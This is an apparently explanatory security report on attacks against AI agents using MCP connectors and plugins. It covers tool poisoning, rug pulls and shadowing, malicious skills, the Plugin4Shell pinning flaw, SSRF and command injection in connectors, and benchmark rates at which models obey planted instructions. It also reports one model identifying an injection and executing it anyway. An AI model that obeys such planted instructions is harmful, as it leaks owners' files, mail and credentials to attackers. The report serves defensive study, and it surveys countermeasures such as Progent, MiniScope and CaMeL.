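Suppose the developer in the running example adds an MCP server that converts times between time zones, so the assistant can schedule calls with customers. If the server runs on the developer's laptop without a sandbox, its code can open the same files as the developer's other programs. It could read a GitHub token from a configuration file without involving the model. If the server runs remotely, it can't open those files, but its operator receives every argument the model sends it and can change the code without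 the developer installing anything.

The model reads the tool descriptions as guidance on when and how to call each tool. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) explains that a dishonest tool author can exaggerate a tool's usefulness so that the model chooses it more often, or add arguments that collect more data than the task needs. For example, if the time-zone converter asked for the full text of a meeting invitation, its author would receive private mail through a call that looks routine.

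### Instructions hidden in descriptions

Tool poisoning means planting instructions for the model in a tool's description. The security company Invariant Labs named the attack in April 2025. Researchers call its two common variants rug pulls and shadowing.

| Attack | Schematic example | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned description | The converter's description tells the model to read a private key file before converting any time | A description only explains what a tool does |
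| Rug pull | The developer approves a harmless description, and a week later the server sends a different one with that instruction added | The model reads what the owner approved |
| Shadowing | The converter's description tells the model to change the recipient whenever it sends mail through another server | A server can affect only its own tools |

*MCP Guardian* (2025) paraphrases a demonstration of shadowing by Invariant Labs, in which a tool that supposedly added two numbers redirected outgoing email. Such an attack doesn't require the mail connector to be malicious or the malicious tool to run. The separation between MCP servers doesn't prevent it, because their tool descriptions share the model's context.

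An application can defend against rug pulls by saving a fingerprint of each description when the owner approves it, and asking for approval again if the description changes. This doesn't catch a description that was malicious from the start, or a server that changes what the tool does while keeping its description the same. Honest developers revise their descriptions too, so the extra requests could add to approval fatigue.

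Shadowing is easier to prevent by keeping servers apart. If the developer runs the time-zone converter in a separate agent that has no mail tools, the converter's description can't redirect mail. But then the assistant can't read a customer's email, convert the time and reply in a single run, which is what the developer wanted the converter for.

### How often models obey a poisoned description

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) was the first large test. It used 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools, and each of its 1,348 test cases added a poisoned tool to a server's real ones. An attack counted as successful if the model called a legitimate tool to do the harmful thing. Blocking the unfamiliar tool would therefore not have protected an owner.

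Across 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average, and 72.8% of the time against OpenAI's o1-mini. The most effective kind changed one argument of a tool call that the user wanted, such as the recipient of an email, and succeeded 46.7% of the time. Models rarely recognised an attack. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in less than 3% of cases. Most unsuccessful attacks failed because the model ignored the instruction.

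Wang and colleagues found that more capable models were often more vulnerable, which they attributed to those models following instructions better. *Weighing the Envelope* still cited this result in November 2026, but the finding no longer holds for the leading models.

Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) published a stronger test the same month, *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*. They tested 18 models in 45 attack scenarios, running each model through 11 agent frameworks, including LangChain, and directly through OpenAI's API. They connected each agent to a legitimate server with five working tools and to a malicious server. Unlike in MCPTox, the tool calls ran, and the researchers operated a server that recorded any secrets it received.

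The attacks succeeded in 2,113 (22.9%) of the combinations of model, framework and scenario tested. Shaikh and Montaruli checked 1,259 transcripts by hand to validate the verdicts, but they defined success broadly. In 64.9% of the successful attacks, the evidence was that the agent issued the attacker's tool call. In another 23%, the agent contacted the attacker's server. The secret verifiably reached the attacker in only 12.1%, which is about 256 confirmed thefts, or roughly 3% of all combinations tested.

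Success rates differed greatly between models. Attacks succeeded in 0.4% of cases against Claude Fable 5 and 49.7% against Amazon Nova Pro. Against Claude Opus 4.8, they succeeded in 8 of 530 cases, and in 223 cases the model explicitly refused and cited the poisoned description. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes identified the attack as a prompt injection and then carried it out, so a model's warning doesn't guarantee that it will refuse.

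The choice of framework mattered much less. Nine of the twelve setups had attack success rates between 23% and 26%, a range that chance could explain. The researchers read the frameworks' code and found no defence designed against tool poisoning, though two frameworks had some protection by accident. Pydantic AI rejects duplicate tool names, which lowered its rate to 16.6%, and AG2 limits how it executes calls, which lowered its rate to 4.6%.

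Shaikh and Montaruli filed five reports with four vendors, who rejected them all. They conclude that no one takes responsibility for the problem at any layer of the software. The vendors have a reasonable defence, since a framework can't reliably tell a harmful instruction from useful guidance, and the owner chose to install the server. But a framework can reject duplicate names, or detect that a description has changed since the owner approved it, without making that distinction.

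#### Why other tests give different rates

*COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher average rate of 64.4% across nine models and 3,375 trials. The best-performing model, Claude Opus 4.7, had a rate of 44.3%. The benchmark covers 25 types of attack, including some on the network connection and the application, so the average doesn't measure how often models obey poisoned descriptions. In one scenario, a malicious server reports that a task succeeded while giving an attacker remote access to the machine. The model sees only the report of success, so improving the model would not prevent this.

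Short tests may also overstate the danger to an agent on a long task. In *SEAL*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) put a simple poisoned description into a task with 20 rounds of tool calls. The description instructed the model to use the malicious tool whenever a certain corrupted text appeared. The larger models sometimes followed the instruction in the early rounds, but the attack's success rate soon fell close to zero. Owners can't rely on this decline, because Zhou and colleagues also found a way to make the effect last.

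A malicious tool may not need a suspicious description, so even a capable model that rejects strange instructions may still call it. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compared two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with three newer ones. In three of the five attacks that relied on the wording of a description, the newer models called the malicious tool less often, by 13 to 18 percentage points. In the two attacks that relied only on the tool being present, the newer models called it 94% and 100% of the time.

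### What scanners catch

Owners can scan a connector before installing it or while it runs. *MCPSecBench* (2025) lists mcp-scan and Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard among the tools that check servers in advance. The simplest scanners look for suspicious patterns in the descriptions. When Shaikh and Montaruli built one from the recommended checks, it caught 20 of their 45 scenarios and wrongly rejected 7.2% of 125 harmless descriptions. Such a filter takes few resources to run, but an attacker can rephrase an instruction until it passes.

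Birhan and colleagues tested a more flexible scanner that used a second model to read the user's request, each tool description and each result, and to allow or block each one. On a subset of eight attacks, it cut the average success rate by about half. It read descriptions only when a server registered its tools, so it would miss a rug pull. It also read each result only after the tool had run, too late to undo the tool's actions.

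*Weighing the Envelope* summarises another proposal, TRUSTDESC, which would ignore the tool author's description and generate a new one from the tool's code. This would remove planted instructions and might reveal a tool that does more than its author described. But it needs the code, which the operator of a remote server may not publish, and it assumes that the published code is the code that runs.

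### Theft in the connector's own code

In 2025, a mail connector called postmark-mcp copied its users' outgoing mail to the connector's author. It could do this without deceiving the model or planting any instructions, even when an agent asked it to send the right message to the right person.

An approval prompt wouldn't have exposed the extra copy, because a prompt shows the tool call, and the call was correct. Narrower permissions wouldn't have helped much either, since a mail connector must be able to send mail. An owner could have found the copy only by reading the connector's code or checking what the mail service sent.

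OpenClaw can be extended with skills, which are instruction files that it adds to the model's context at the start of a session. It can load them from ClawHub, its public marketplace. According to Suwansathit and colleagues, the agent gives a skill's instructions the same authority as the operator's. If an owner installs a malicious skill, its author therefore has much more influence over the agent than someone who sends it an email.

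Suwansathit and colleagues describe one malicious skill that installed harmful software in two stages. Its instructions worked through the model's context and bypassed the component that decides which commands may run. They classified 28 of the 470 OpenClaw advisories they studied as plugin and skill distribution, up from seven in their February count. An advisory describes a security flaw, so these figures don't show how many malicious skills were on ClawHub.

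The security company AIR has published larger numbers. Its *Plugin4Shell* describes an earlier experiment in which AIR's researchers built a malicious skill that gave them control of more than 26,000 agents. It also reports that 925 skills already in use were hijacked through takeovers of their repositories, affecting 134,000 agents. AIR, which sells a vetted marketplace as an alternative to the open ones, produced these counts itself. They measure how many agents were exposed, not how many owners were harmed.

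#### Registries and signatures

A registry can make attacks harder by reviewing new connectors, removing those found to be malicious, and preventing impostors from reusing a name. *MCP-DPT* (2026) describes attacks that point an existing server's identifier at a different program, and others that use fake installers. But a review covers only the version the reviewer saw. The hijacked skills in AIR's count had been in use before someone took over their repositories, so a review before then would have found nothing wrong.

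A digital signature shows who published a piece of software and that nobody has altered it since. *AEGIS* (2026) cites two proposals for applying this kind of proof to MCP: ETDI, which adds OAuth to tool definitions, and a scheme for signed tool manifests. The compromised Cline release lacked proof of origin, which showed that signatures are useful against a stolen publishing token.

A signature doesn't show that the software is harmless. The author of postmark-mcp could have signed it, and every signature check would have passed.

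### Why a pinned plugin could still change

Pinning is the usual defence against malicious updates. A plugin marketplace lists where an agent can download each plugin, often from a repository managed with the version-control program Git. Reviewers can check one version and pin the plugin to its commit, a snapshot of the code that Git identifies with a 40-character string. If the author later adds harmful code, the agent should still install the reviewed version.

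On 17 September 2026, AIR disclosed a flaw called Plugin4Shell that broke this protection in the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. The agents asked Git for the pinned commit but never checked which code they received. In Git, a branch (a named line of development) can have a name that looks exactly like a commit's identifier, and Git may then choose the branch. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore deliver different code while the agent still reported installing the pinned version. Gemini CLI had a similar flaw involving a different name.

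The attacker needed control of the plugin's repository, perhaps through a maintainer's stolen account. The victim needed only to have the plugin installed, with no click required. The new code then ran with the permissions of the person using the agent. Constantin (2026) explains in *Plugin4Shell* that the fix is a single check after the download, which stops the installation if the code doesn't match the pin.

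The vendors responded very differently. This was the position in late September, according to Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026):

| Agent | Response |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.179, dated 16 June, but didn't mention it in the release notes |
| Codex | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.146.0 and listed the change publicly |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported |
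| Gemini CLI | Google won't fix it, because it is retiring the program for most users |

According to GitHub's documentation, later changes in a plugin's branches would not affect a pinned plugin. As of 18 September, none of the four vendors had published a security advisory, and the flaw had no CVE number, the standard identifier for a known vulnerability. Companies that rely on these identifiers to find outdated software could easily have missed the flaw.

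AIR's headline figure of "millions of agents" affected by the flaw counts users of the four products, not people with a plugin that an attacker controlled. AIR notes that a marketplace can block the main version of the attack by accepting only repositories on hosts that reject branch names resembling commit identifiers, which in practice means GitHub. This restriction doesn't help users of Gemini CLI, and it excludes other hosts that the agents officially support. AIR also calls Plugin4Shell the first supply-chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem, which is doubtful because the attack on Cline happened seven months earlier.

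Pinning is still worthwhile when the agent verifies the result, but it works only for code that the owner downloads. The operator of a remote MCP server can replace the program at any time, and the owner has no copy to compare it with.

### Honest connectors with ordinary flaws

A badly written connector can let an attacker in even if its author means no harm. Most of the flaws that allow this are old ones from web programming, but agents make them easier to reach. For example, a developer may trust the arguments of a tool call because they come from the owner's own agent, even though the model may have taken them from a stranger's email.

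| Flaw | What goes wrong | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Command injection | The connector puts an argument into a shell command, and part of the argument runs as a command of its own | Call a library function instead of the shell, and accept only expected values |
| Path traversal | A file name leads out of the permitted folder | Work out the real location first, then check it |
| Request to an internal address | A web-fetch tool accepts the address of a private service | Check the destination at the moment of connection |
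| Exposed endpoint | Anyone on the internet can call the tools | Require a login, or accept connections only from the same machine |

*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives CVE-2025-68144 and CVE-2025-68145 as examples of the first two in published MCP servers. Client applications have similar flaws. One program ran text from an API's description as a command (CVE-2026-22785), and another let a link install a new server without asking the user clearly enough (CVE-2026-23523). *MCPSecBench* describes a flaw in mcp-remote, a client program, that let a malicious server run any command on the user's machine.

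Requests to internal addresses, known as server-side request forgery, are especially dangerous on cloud machines. Many can get their own credentials from an address that outsiders can't reach. If a connector with a web-fetch tool runs on such a machine, a planted instruction could lead the model to fetch that address, and the connector would return the credentials as if they were a web page.

*Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) describes two ways around a block on that one address. A site's name can point to a public address when the connector checks it and to a private one a moment later, or a permitted page can redirect the connector to a forbidden one. The connector therefore has to check the address it actually connects to, and check again after each redirect. Syed cites public reports of this flaw in a web-fetching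 server from the MCP project's own collection and in Microsoft's browser-automation server.

Syed is less reliable on the protocol itself. Syed says in the draft that the MCP specification has no binding security requirements, but its authorization rules include many, such as the ban on token passthrough. Syed also wants servers to refuse tool calls until the opening handshake is complete, but the July 2026 version of the specification removed that handshake.

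#### How common are these flaws?

Nobody has a reliable figure for how common flaws are across MCP servers as a whole. The largest live survey, by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, covered only authentication flaws.

Padilla tested 414 running servers for a wider range of problems. The audit found critical cases of tool poisoning, command injection and requests to internal addresses, and 83 servers accepted malformed messages or input that broke their own rules. Padilla reported 68 vulnerabilities through GitHub's advisory system. By August 2026, 19 of them were public and 49 were still confidential, to give maintainers time to fix them. The public reports are the best evidence because other people can examine them. Several of the 68 reports may concern the same server, so dividing 68 by 414 wouldn't give the share of servers with a serious flaw.

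*MCP-38* (2026) repeats an industry estimate that up to 30% of tested servers are vulnerable to server-side request forgery. That figure is an upper limit, and it may not apply to servers outside the tested group. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* finds that most disclosed MCP flaws are severe and come from failures to check input, so developers have reason to review input checks first. But researchers have more reason to report severe flaws than minor ones, so disclosed flaws will tend to be more severe than the average flaw.

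An owner can limit the damage from badly written or malicious code by restricting what the connector's process can reach. Syed recommends that the operating system or a container enforce limits on outgoing connections, so that they hold even if the connector's own checks fail. The time-zone converter needs neither internet access nor the developer's files, so it could run in a sandbox that blocks both, where its code could not read the files or send them anywhere. A mail connector is harder to confine because it needs the owner's mail and a connection to the mail service, and a program like postmark-mcp could send its extra copies through that same connection.

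## How well do current models resist instructions planted in what they read?

Even a trustworthy mail connector brings text from strangers into the model's context, and many agent designs rely on the model to distinguish that text from the owner's request. Leading models do this much better than they did a year ago. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of planted instructions in the company's own tests, so attacks succeeded 0.21% of the time. But in two other tests of GPT-6 Astra, attacks succeeded around 8% of the time.

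### Training on an order of authority

OpenAI trains its models to follow an order of authority among instructions, which it calls the instruction hierarchy. A developer's rules for an application come first, then the user's requests. The model should treat text returned by a tool only as information, even if it contains instructions. In the running example, the assistant should use a customer's email to write the bug report and ignore any request in it for a private file.

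The model learns this order from examples, so developers need many examples of attempts to break it. OpenAI gets them from GPT-Red, a model built to attack other models. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-Red learned through self-play that rewarded successful attacks. OpenAI then trains its main models to resist those attacks while still finishing the legitimate task. Google DeepMind (2025) describes a similar process for Gemini. An automated attacker planted requests for sensitive information in realistic scenarios, and Google DeepMind trained Gemini to ignore them and answer the user's original request.

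Developers can't simply train a model to ignore every instruction it reads, because owners sometimes want it to follow them. When an owner writes "do what the accountant asks in this email", the model has to judge how much authority that gives the email.

Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may contain the same attack thousands of times. A model trained on such a collection may learn to recognize that attack rather than injection attacks in general.

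### Markers around outside content

The model also needs information about where each piece of text came from. According to OpenClaw's *Prompt injection*, the gateway puts markers before and after web pages, email bodies and files, labelling the text between them as external and untrusted. It usually adds a longer security notice.

An attacker may try to fake this kind of structure. A chat model's input contains special strings that show where a system message or a user's turn begins. If an email contains one of these strings and the software running the model treats it as real, the email's text can appear to come from the owner or the framework. OpenClaw therefore removes the common strings from outside content. This matters most for models that owners host themselves, because OpenAI and Anthropic clean their models' input themselves.

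Ordinary code removes the strings on its list, so this protection doesn't depend on the model. The markers do depend on it, as does any other label in the context. Owners can also switch off the markers for incoming Gmail messages, though OpenClaw advises against this except during short debugging sessions.

Microsoft uses a similar technique called spotlighting, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Google's technique, called security thought reinforcement, adds reminders to keep to the user's task.

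### Classifiers for text and actions

A classifier is a separate model that looks for attacks. Some classifiers screen text before the main model acts on it, as Google's do for Gemini. Microsoft used one to screen text for Copilot, but the EchoLeak email got past it.

Other classifiers, such as OpenAI's reviewer for Codex, examine the tool calls an agent proposes. An attacker can't easily disguise a call that sends a private file to an unknown website by rewording the email that prompted it. But a classifier that sees only the proposed call can miss a leak like GitLost, in which the agent posted private text in a comment it was allowed to make.

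Anthropic measures how often attacks succeed with and without its added safeguards. VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attacker targeting Claude Opus 4.8 in a coding environment succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts without safeguards and 2.09% with them. The safeguards helped less against a persistent attacker in tests of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer through its screen. According to VentureBeat, they reduced the chance of at least one success within 200 attempts only from 78.6% to 57.1%. The models and settings differ, but persistence helps an attacker because a single success is enough.

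### Results from 2026

Early tests used fixed attacks. AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024, gave agents everyday tasks, such as handling email, and planted hostile instructions in their tools' results. Many fixed tests are too easy for newer models. OpenAI has retired two of its own, including one for connectors, because recent models pass almost every case.

Several current figures come from benchmarks by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5, and Digital Applied (2026) gives those for Claude Fable 5. In *FrontierBreach*, an outside test, the security vendor PromptArmor planted attacks in long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio.

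| Model | Setting | Attempts | Could the attacker adapt? | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's tests of instructions in outside content | Rate per attack | Automated attacker; adaptation not specified | 0.21% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan: coding, tools and computer use, with safeguards | 15 per scenario | No, attacks from earlier contests | 8.5% | OpenAI |
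| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan: general test | 15 | Benchmark attacks | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding | 200 per scenario | Yes | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Office tasks | 5 per case | No, same cases for every model | 2.4% | PromptArmor |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Office tasks | 5 per case | No | 4.3% | PromptArmor |
| GPT-6 Astra | Office tasks | 5 per case | No | 7.6% | PromptArmor |
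| Claude Fable 5.2 | Office tasks | 5 per case | No | 10.0% | PromptArmor |

Only PromptArmor's four rows allow a comparison between companies, because it ran every model on the same cases at medium effort. But the 95% margins of error are 3.8 percentage points either way for GPT-6 Astra and 4.2 for Claude Fable 5.2, so chance could explain the difference between those two. The range across all the models is more informative, because attacks succeeded in 34.9% of cases on average across the first 21 models PromptArmor tested and in 91.4% against Grok 4.5. PromptArmor benefits if agents look vulnerable, and it built its cases from attack methods its own team had found, so the rates don't describe ordinary email.

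The choice of test can affect the measured success rate of attacks more than the choice of model. Indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of GPT-6 Astra, succeeded at a rate of 3.77% in OpenAI's tests, 27.0% within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark and 33.3% in PromptArmor's. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) proposes an adaptive method that changes one variable at a time, which would help separate the effect of the model from that of the test.

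OpenAI's 0.21% is probably the most favourable figure in the table, because GPT-Red generated attacks for both the training and the test. OpenAI says half the prompts in its jailbreak tests came from an attacker it had kept out of training, but it describes no such separation for prompt injection.

The improvement within each company is clearer than any comparison between companies. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the attack success rate fell from 27.0% to 8.5% in one generation of OpenAI's models, and from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 at Anthropic. Claude Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. Later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described the model they share as the company's most robust so far on an external benchmark for indirect injection.

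OpenAI also tested how agents respond to a message board full of improper instructions, such as requests to disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs. GPT-6 Astra followed them in no runs, although it still interacted with the board in 27%.

### Attackers who adapt

In a fixed test, the attacks stay the same while developers improve the model, but a real attacker can study the finished defence and design an attack for it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 published defences, including trained models, special prompts and classifiers. Most were originally reported to keep attackers' success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

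An adaptive attack can work by trial and error. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes one method in which an attacking model suggests an instruction, the system under test returns a score for how close it came to working, and the attacker revises it. Another method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning, tries many candidates, drops the weak ones and develops the rest, without knowing how the target works. SecurityWeek reports that in an email scenario this method succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained to resist injections.

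Penligent, a security vendor, reports a similar result in AgentDojo, where the US standards agency NIST wrote new attacks for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one.

Those models are old, and recent ones also do far better against adaptive attackers. The 0.41% for Claude Fable 5 came from a test that allowed adaptation, and the equivalent figure for Claude Opus 4.8 was 2.09%. But the results of an adaptive test depend on the attacker's skill. In *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, Heaton (2026) reports that a commissioned test of Claude Code's automatic mode ran 72 scenarios ten times each without a successful attack, but that Johann Rehberger's targeted attack later succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time on a small sample.

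Attackers with no special method also succeed less often than these numbers might suggest. In a public challenge to attack an AI assistant, about 6,000 attempts failed. Willison (2026) takes this as a sign that the laboratories' training makes attacks much harder, but still advises against any system in which an injection could cause irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attack might succeed.

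### Repeated emails to an open mailbox

The developer's mailbox accepts mail from anyone, so an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has the same probability of success, p, and the attempts are independent, then the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose the assistant reads every incoming email and each malicious one has a 0.2% chance of working, close to the rate in OpenAI's tests. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.998^100, or about 18%, for 100 malicious emails and about 86% for 1,000.

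| Chance per email | 10 emails | 100 emails | 1,000 emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.2% | 2.0% | 18% | 86% |
| 0.02% | 0.2% | 2.0% | 18% |

If a model is ten times as resistant, an attacker must send about ten times as many emails for the same chance of success. This helps against someone writing each message by hand, but much less against a program that can write and send thousands. The attacker can also spread the emails across many people. Under the same assumptions, sending one email to each of 1,000 owners has an 86% chance of working on at least one.

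Attempts aren't independent, so the formula can overstate or understate the risk. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives a success rate of 4.7% for a single strong attack in a Gray Swan benchmark. The formula would give 38% after ten attempts and more than 99% after 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. An average of 4.7% can include some targets that are easy to attack and others that are almost impossible. The easy ones fail early, and further attempts on the rest achieve little. Sending the same email twice also adds little if the model rejects it for the same reason each time.

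The formula can also understate the risk, because it assumes that p stays the same with every attempt. If attackers can see how the agent responds, they can improve the next email and raise p. They may not even need to test on the owner's agent, since anyone can set up an agent with the same commercial model and a copy of OpenClaw, then try emails on it until one works. The first message that reaches the owner may then have a much higher chance of success than the published average. The same message may also work on many other owners' agents, so many could fail at once.

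### Why a low rate is not an access control

A better model greatly reduces the risk. It defeats most crude or copied attacks and makes targeted ones take more effort. OpenClaw recommends the strongest available model for any agent with tools, but calls this only the "first and cheapest layer". It tells owners to rely on tool rules, approvals and sandboxing wherever a failure would do damage they couldn't accept.

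An access control's result doesn't depend on how someone words a request or how many times they try. Access controls can have bugs, like the display-name flaw in OpenClaw's Discord allowlist, but a developer can find the faulty comparison, correct it and test the correction. When a model follows a planted instruction, the developer can train it to reject that sentence but can't be sure it will reject every rewording.

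An email can also do harm without containing an instruction. An invoice with a false bank account number may lead the assistant to give the owner wrong payment details, even if the model perfectly distinguishes the owner's commands from everyone else's. In the four-framework experiment by Lazer and colleagues, agents repeated most of the false claims planted in their conversations.

The acceptable failure rate depends on what the agent can do. If it only drafts replies that the owner reads before sending, a 0.2% chance of following a stranger's instruction may be tolerable given the time it saves. If it can publish private code or delete a mailbox without asking, one successful attack among 1,000 emails may do permanent harm.

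## Which restrictions still hold when the model has been deceived?

If one of those 1,000 emails works, the assistant does whatever the stranger wrote. Protection then has to come from code outside the model that applies the same rules whatever the model has read. GitHub token permissions work this way, but an owner sets them once for all tasks. Researchers have built systems that fit permissions to a single task, separate planning from reading, or track where each piece of data came from.

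Agent frameworks rarely include such checks. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) found that the frameworks it audited control which tools an agent has but don't, by default, authorise each call. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), least privilege can also restrict tools to the steps that need them, and limit the arguments in each call, how much of the result the model gets back, and how much authority a helper agent inherits.

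### Permissions fitted to the task

Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks every tool call against a short list of rules. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments. A call that matches no rule doesn't run, and a rule that forbids a call overrides one that allows it.

For the request to turn a customer's email into a public bug report, the policy could be this short (in simplified notation):

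```
allow search_emails  when sender == "customer@example.com"
allow create_issue   when repository == "owner/public-app"
```

If the customer's email asks for a file from the private repository, the call fails because no rule allows reading repositories. The model also can't send data to a website, because no rule allows web requests, and it can't search for bank statements from other senders. It can still put any text in the issue, including private notes about the owner that the framework has already added to its context.

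A language model writes the first policy from the owner's request, before the agent has read anything from outside. The agent may learn during the task that it needs other tools, so Progent lets the model propose changes. An attacker could influence those proposals. Progent therefore compares the old and new policies with a solver, a program that can prove whether one set of logical conditions includes another. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, the new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when:

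A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A policy change needs approval if the new policy would allow any call that the old one didn't. A deceived model can therefore propose adding `send_email` but can't add it unnoticed.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, with OpenAI's gpt-4o both running the agent and writing the policies. The attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests Progent approved every wider policy automatically, to simulate a careless owner. When a person reviewed the policies instead, the AgentDojo rate fell to zero. Only 6% of policy updates were wide enough to need approval.

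gpt-4o is an old model that attackers can deceive easily, so much of that improvement would be smaller today. With Claude Sonnet 4, the rate started at 6.8% and fell to 0.5%. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in a tool's result could cause an update to loosen the policy. The solver detects the loosening, but the owner is protected only if someone then refuses it.

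Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, avoid having a model write the policy. Their system uses the OAuth scopes that services already publish. It reads from a service's documentation which API methods each scope allows, and ranks a scope above another if it allows all the same methods and more. The agent submits its plan as a list of calls, and MiniScope looks for the cheapest set of scopes that covers every call:

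minimise Σ cost(v) · x(v)

Here x(v) is 1 if MiniScope requests scope v and 0 if it doesn't, and the cost is the number of API methods that the scope allows. MiniScope then prompts the owner to allow the requested scopes once, for the session, or always. It keeps the real credentials away from the agent and checks each call before forwarding it.

In one example, an owner asks the agent to reply to an email about an event. The agent gets read-only access and opens the email, which contains an instruction to delete the message after replying. The agent's new plan needs full access to Gmail, so MiniScope asks the owner for it. An owner who notices the mention of deletion can refuse, but then the reply isn't sent either.

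MiniScope can restrict an agent only as finely as the scopes allow, so once the owner has approved `gmail.send`, the agent can write to anyone. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They measured permissions, delay and effort rather than successful attacks. On synthetic requests for ten real applications, MiniScope slowed the agent by only a few per cent. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, it asked for confirmation 18% to 60% of the time, depending on the type of user.

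*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope's designers don't discuss whether only one set of scopes has the lowest value under their formula. Two sets could tie and expose different data, and the formula provides no way to choose between them.

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) can make finer distinctions than scopes do. Each permission combines an action, such as reading, with a resource, such as `Year(2026)::Month(October)` in a calendar. When the agent makes a call, AC4A works out which resources the call needs and lets it run only if the owner has granted all of them.

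A version of AC4A for email could grant an agent permission to read only the messages from one accountant, a permission that neither Gmail nor Outlook offers. Someone would first have to write the code that matches each mail request to the right senders, and the restriction would depend entirely on that code being correct.

### Planning before reading

In all three systems, the model that reads a stranger's email can also choose the next tool call. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zürich introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), gives these two jobs to different models. The paper describes CaMeL as a protective layer that can be placed around any language model.

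Suppose the developer writes, "Email the release plan to Priya. Her address is in the meeting notes."

1. A planning model receives this request and the list of tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which opens the notes, extracts Priya's address, opens the release plan and sends it to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It opens the notes and records where the text came from and who may read it.
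3. A second model reads the notes and returns an address. This model has no tools. A planted sentence can make it return the wrong address, but can't add a step to the program.
4. The interpreter opens the release plan and records who may read it, such as the four people with whom the developer has shared the file.
5. Before sending, the interpreter applies the policy for outgoing mail. The address came from the notes and not from the developer, so the policy requires that its owner already has permission to read the plan. Priya does, and the message goes out. If an attacker has replaced the address, the interpreter stops the message or asks the developer.

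Without the check in step 5, the attacker could have received the file even though the developer wanted every step in the program. CaMeL calls the records of where data came from and who may read it "capabilities". Even with these records, the message still goes to the wrong person if someone edits the notes to put a colleague's address beside Priya's name and that colleague is also allowed to read the plan.

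According to Aktagon's *CaMeL* (2026), the system solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. It reduced successful attacks against Gemini 2.5 Pro from 300 to zero. With some other models, a few attacks still counted as successful, but they only changed the text of an answer, which CaMeL doesn't try to prevent.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, saw CaMeL as a break from two and a half years of very little progress towards a robust solution. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) is more critical of the details, arguing that Python's flexibility makes it hard to prove in advance where a program will send information. But it explains why a sandbox can't replace CaMeL. If the sandbox permits outgoing email, a planted instruction can make the agent put private data in an ordinary-looking message, whereas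 CaMeL checks where the message's data came from.

### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control means tracking where data came from and restricting where it may go or which actions it may influence. FIDES, which Microsoft researchers presented in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), does this by attaching two labels to everything in the model's context, one for whether the data comes from a trusted source and one for who may read it. When data is combined, the stricter labels apply to the whole.

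| In the assistant's context | Source | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's request | Trusted | The owner |
| A customer's email | Untrusted | The owner and the customer |
| A file from the private repository | Trusted | The owner |
| All three together | Untrusted | The owner |

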